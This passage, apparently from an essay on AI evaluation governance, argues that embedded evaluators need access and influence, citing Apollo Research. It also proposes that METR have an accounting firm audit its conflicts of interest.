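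Better appointments would not help much if companies could ignore the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would benefit from more access and resources, but the warning is sensible.

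Some improvements need no new institution. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. Because the firm would have no friends at Constellation, it could apply the reasonable-person test in METR's place and examine METR's government funders as closely as its links to Anthropic.
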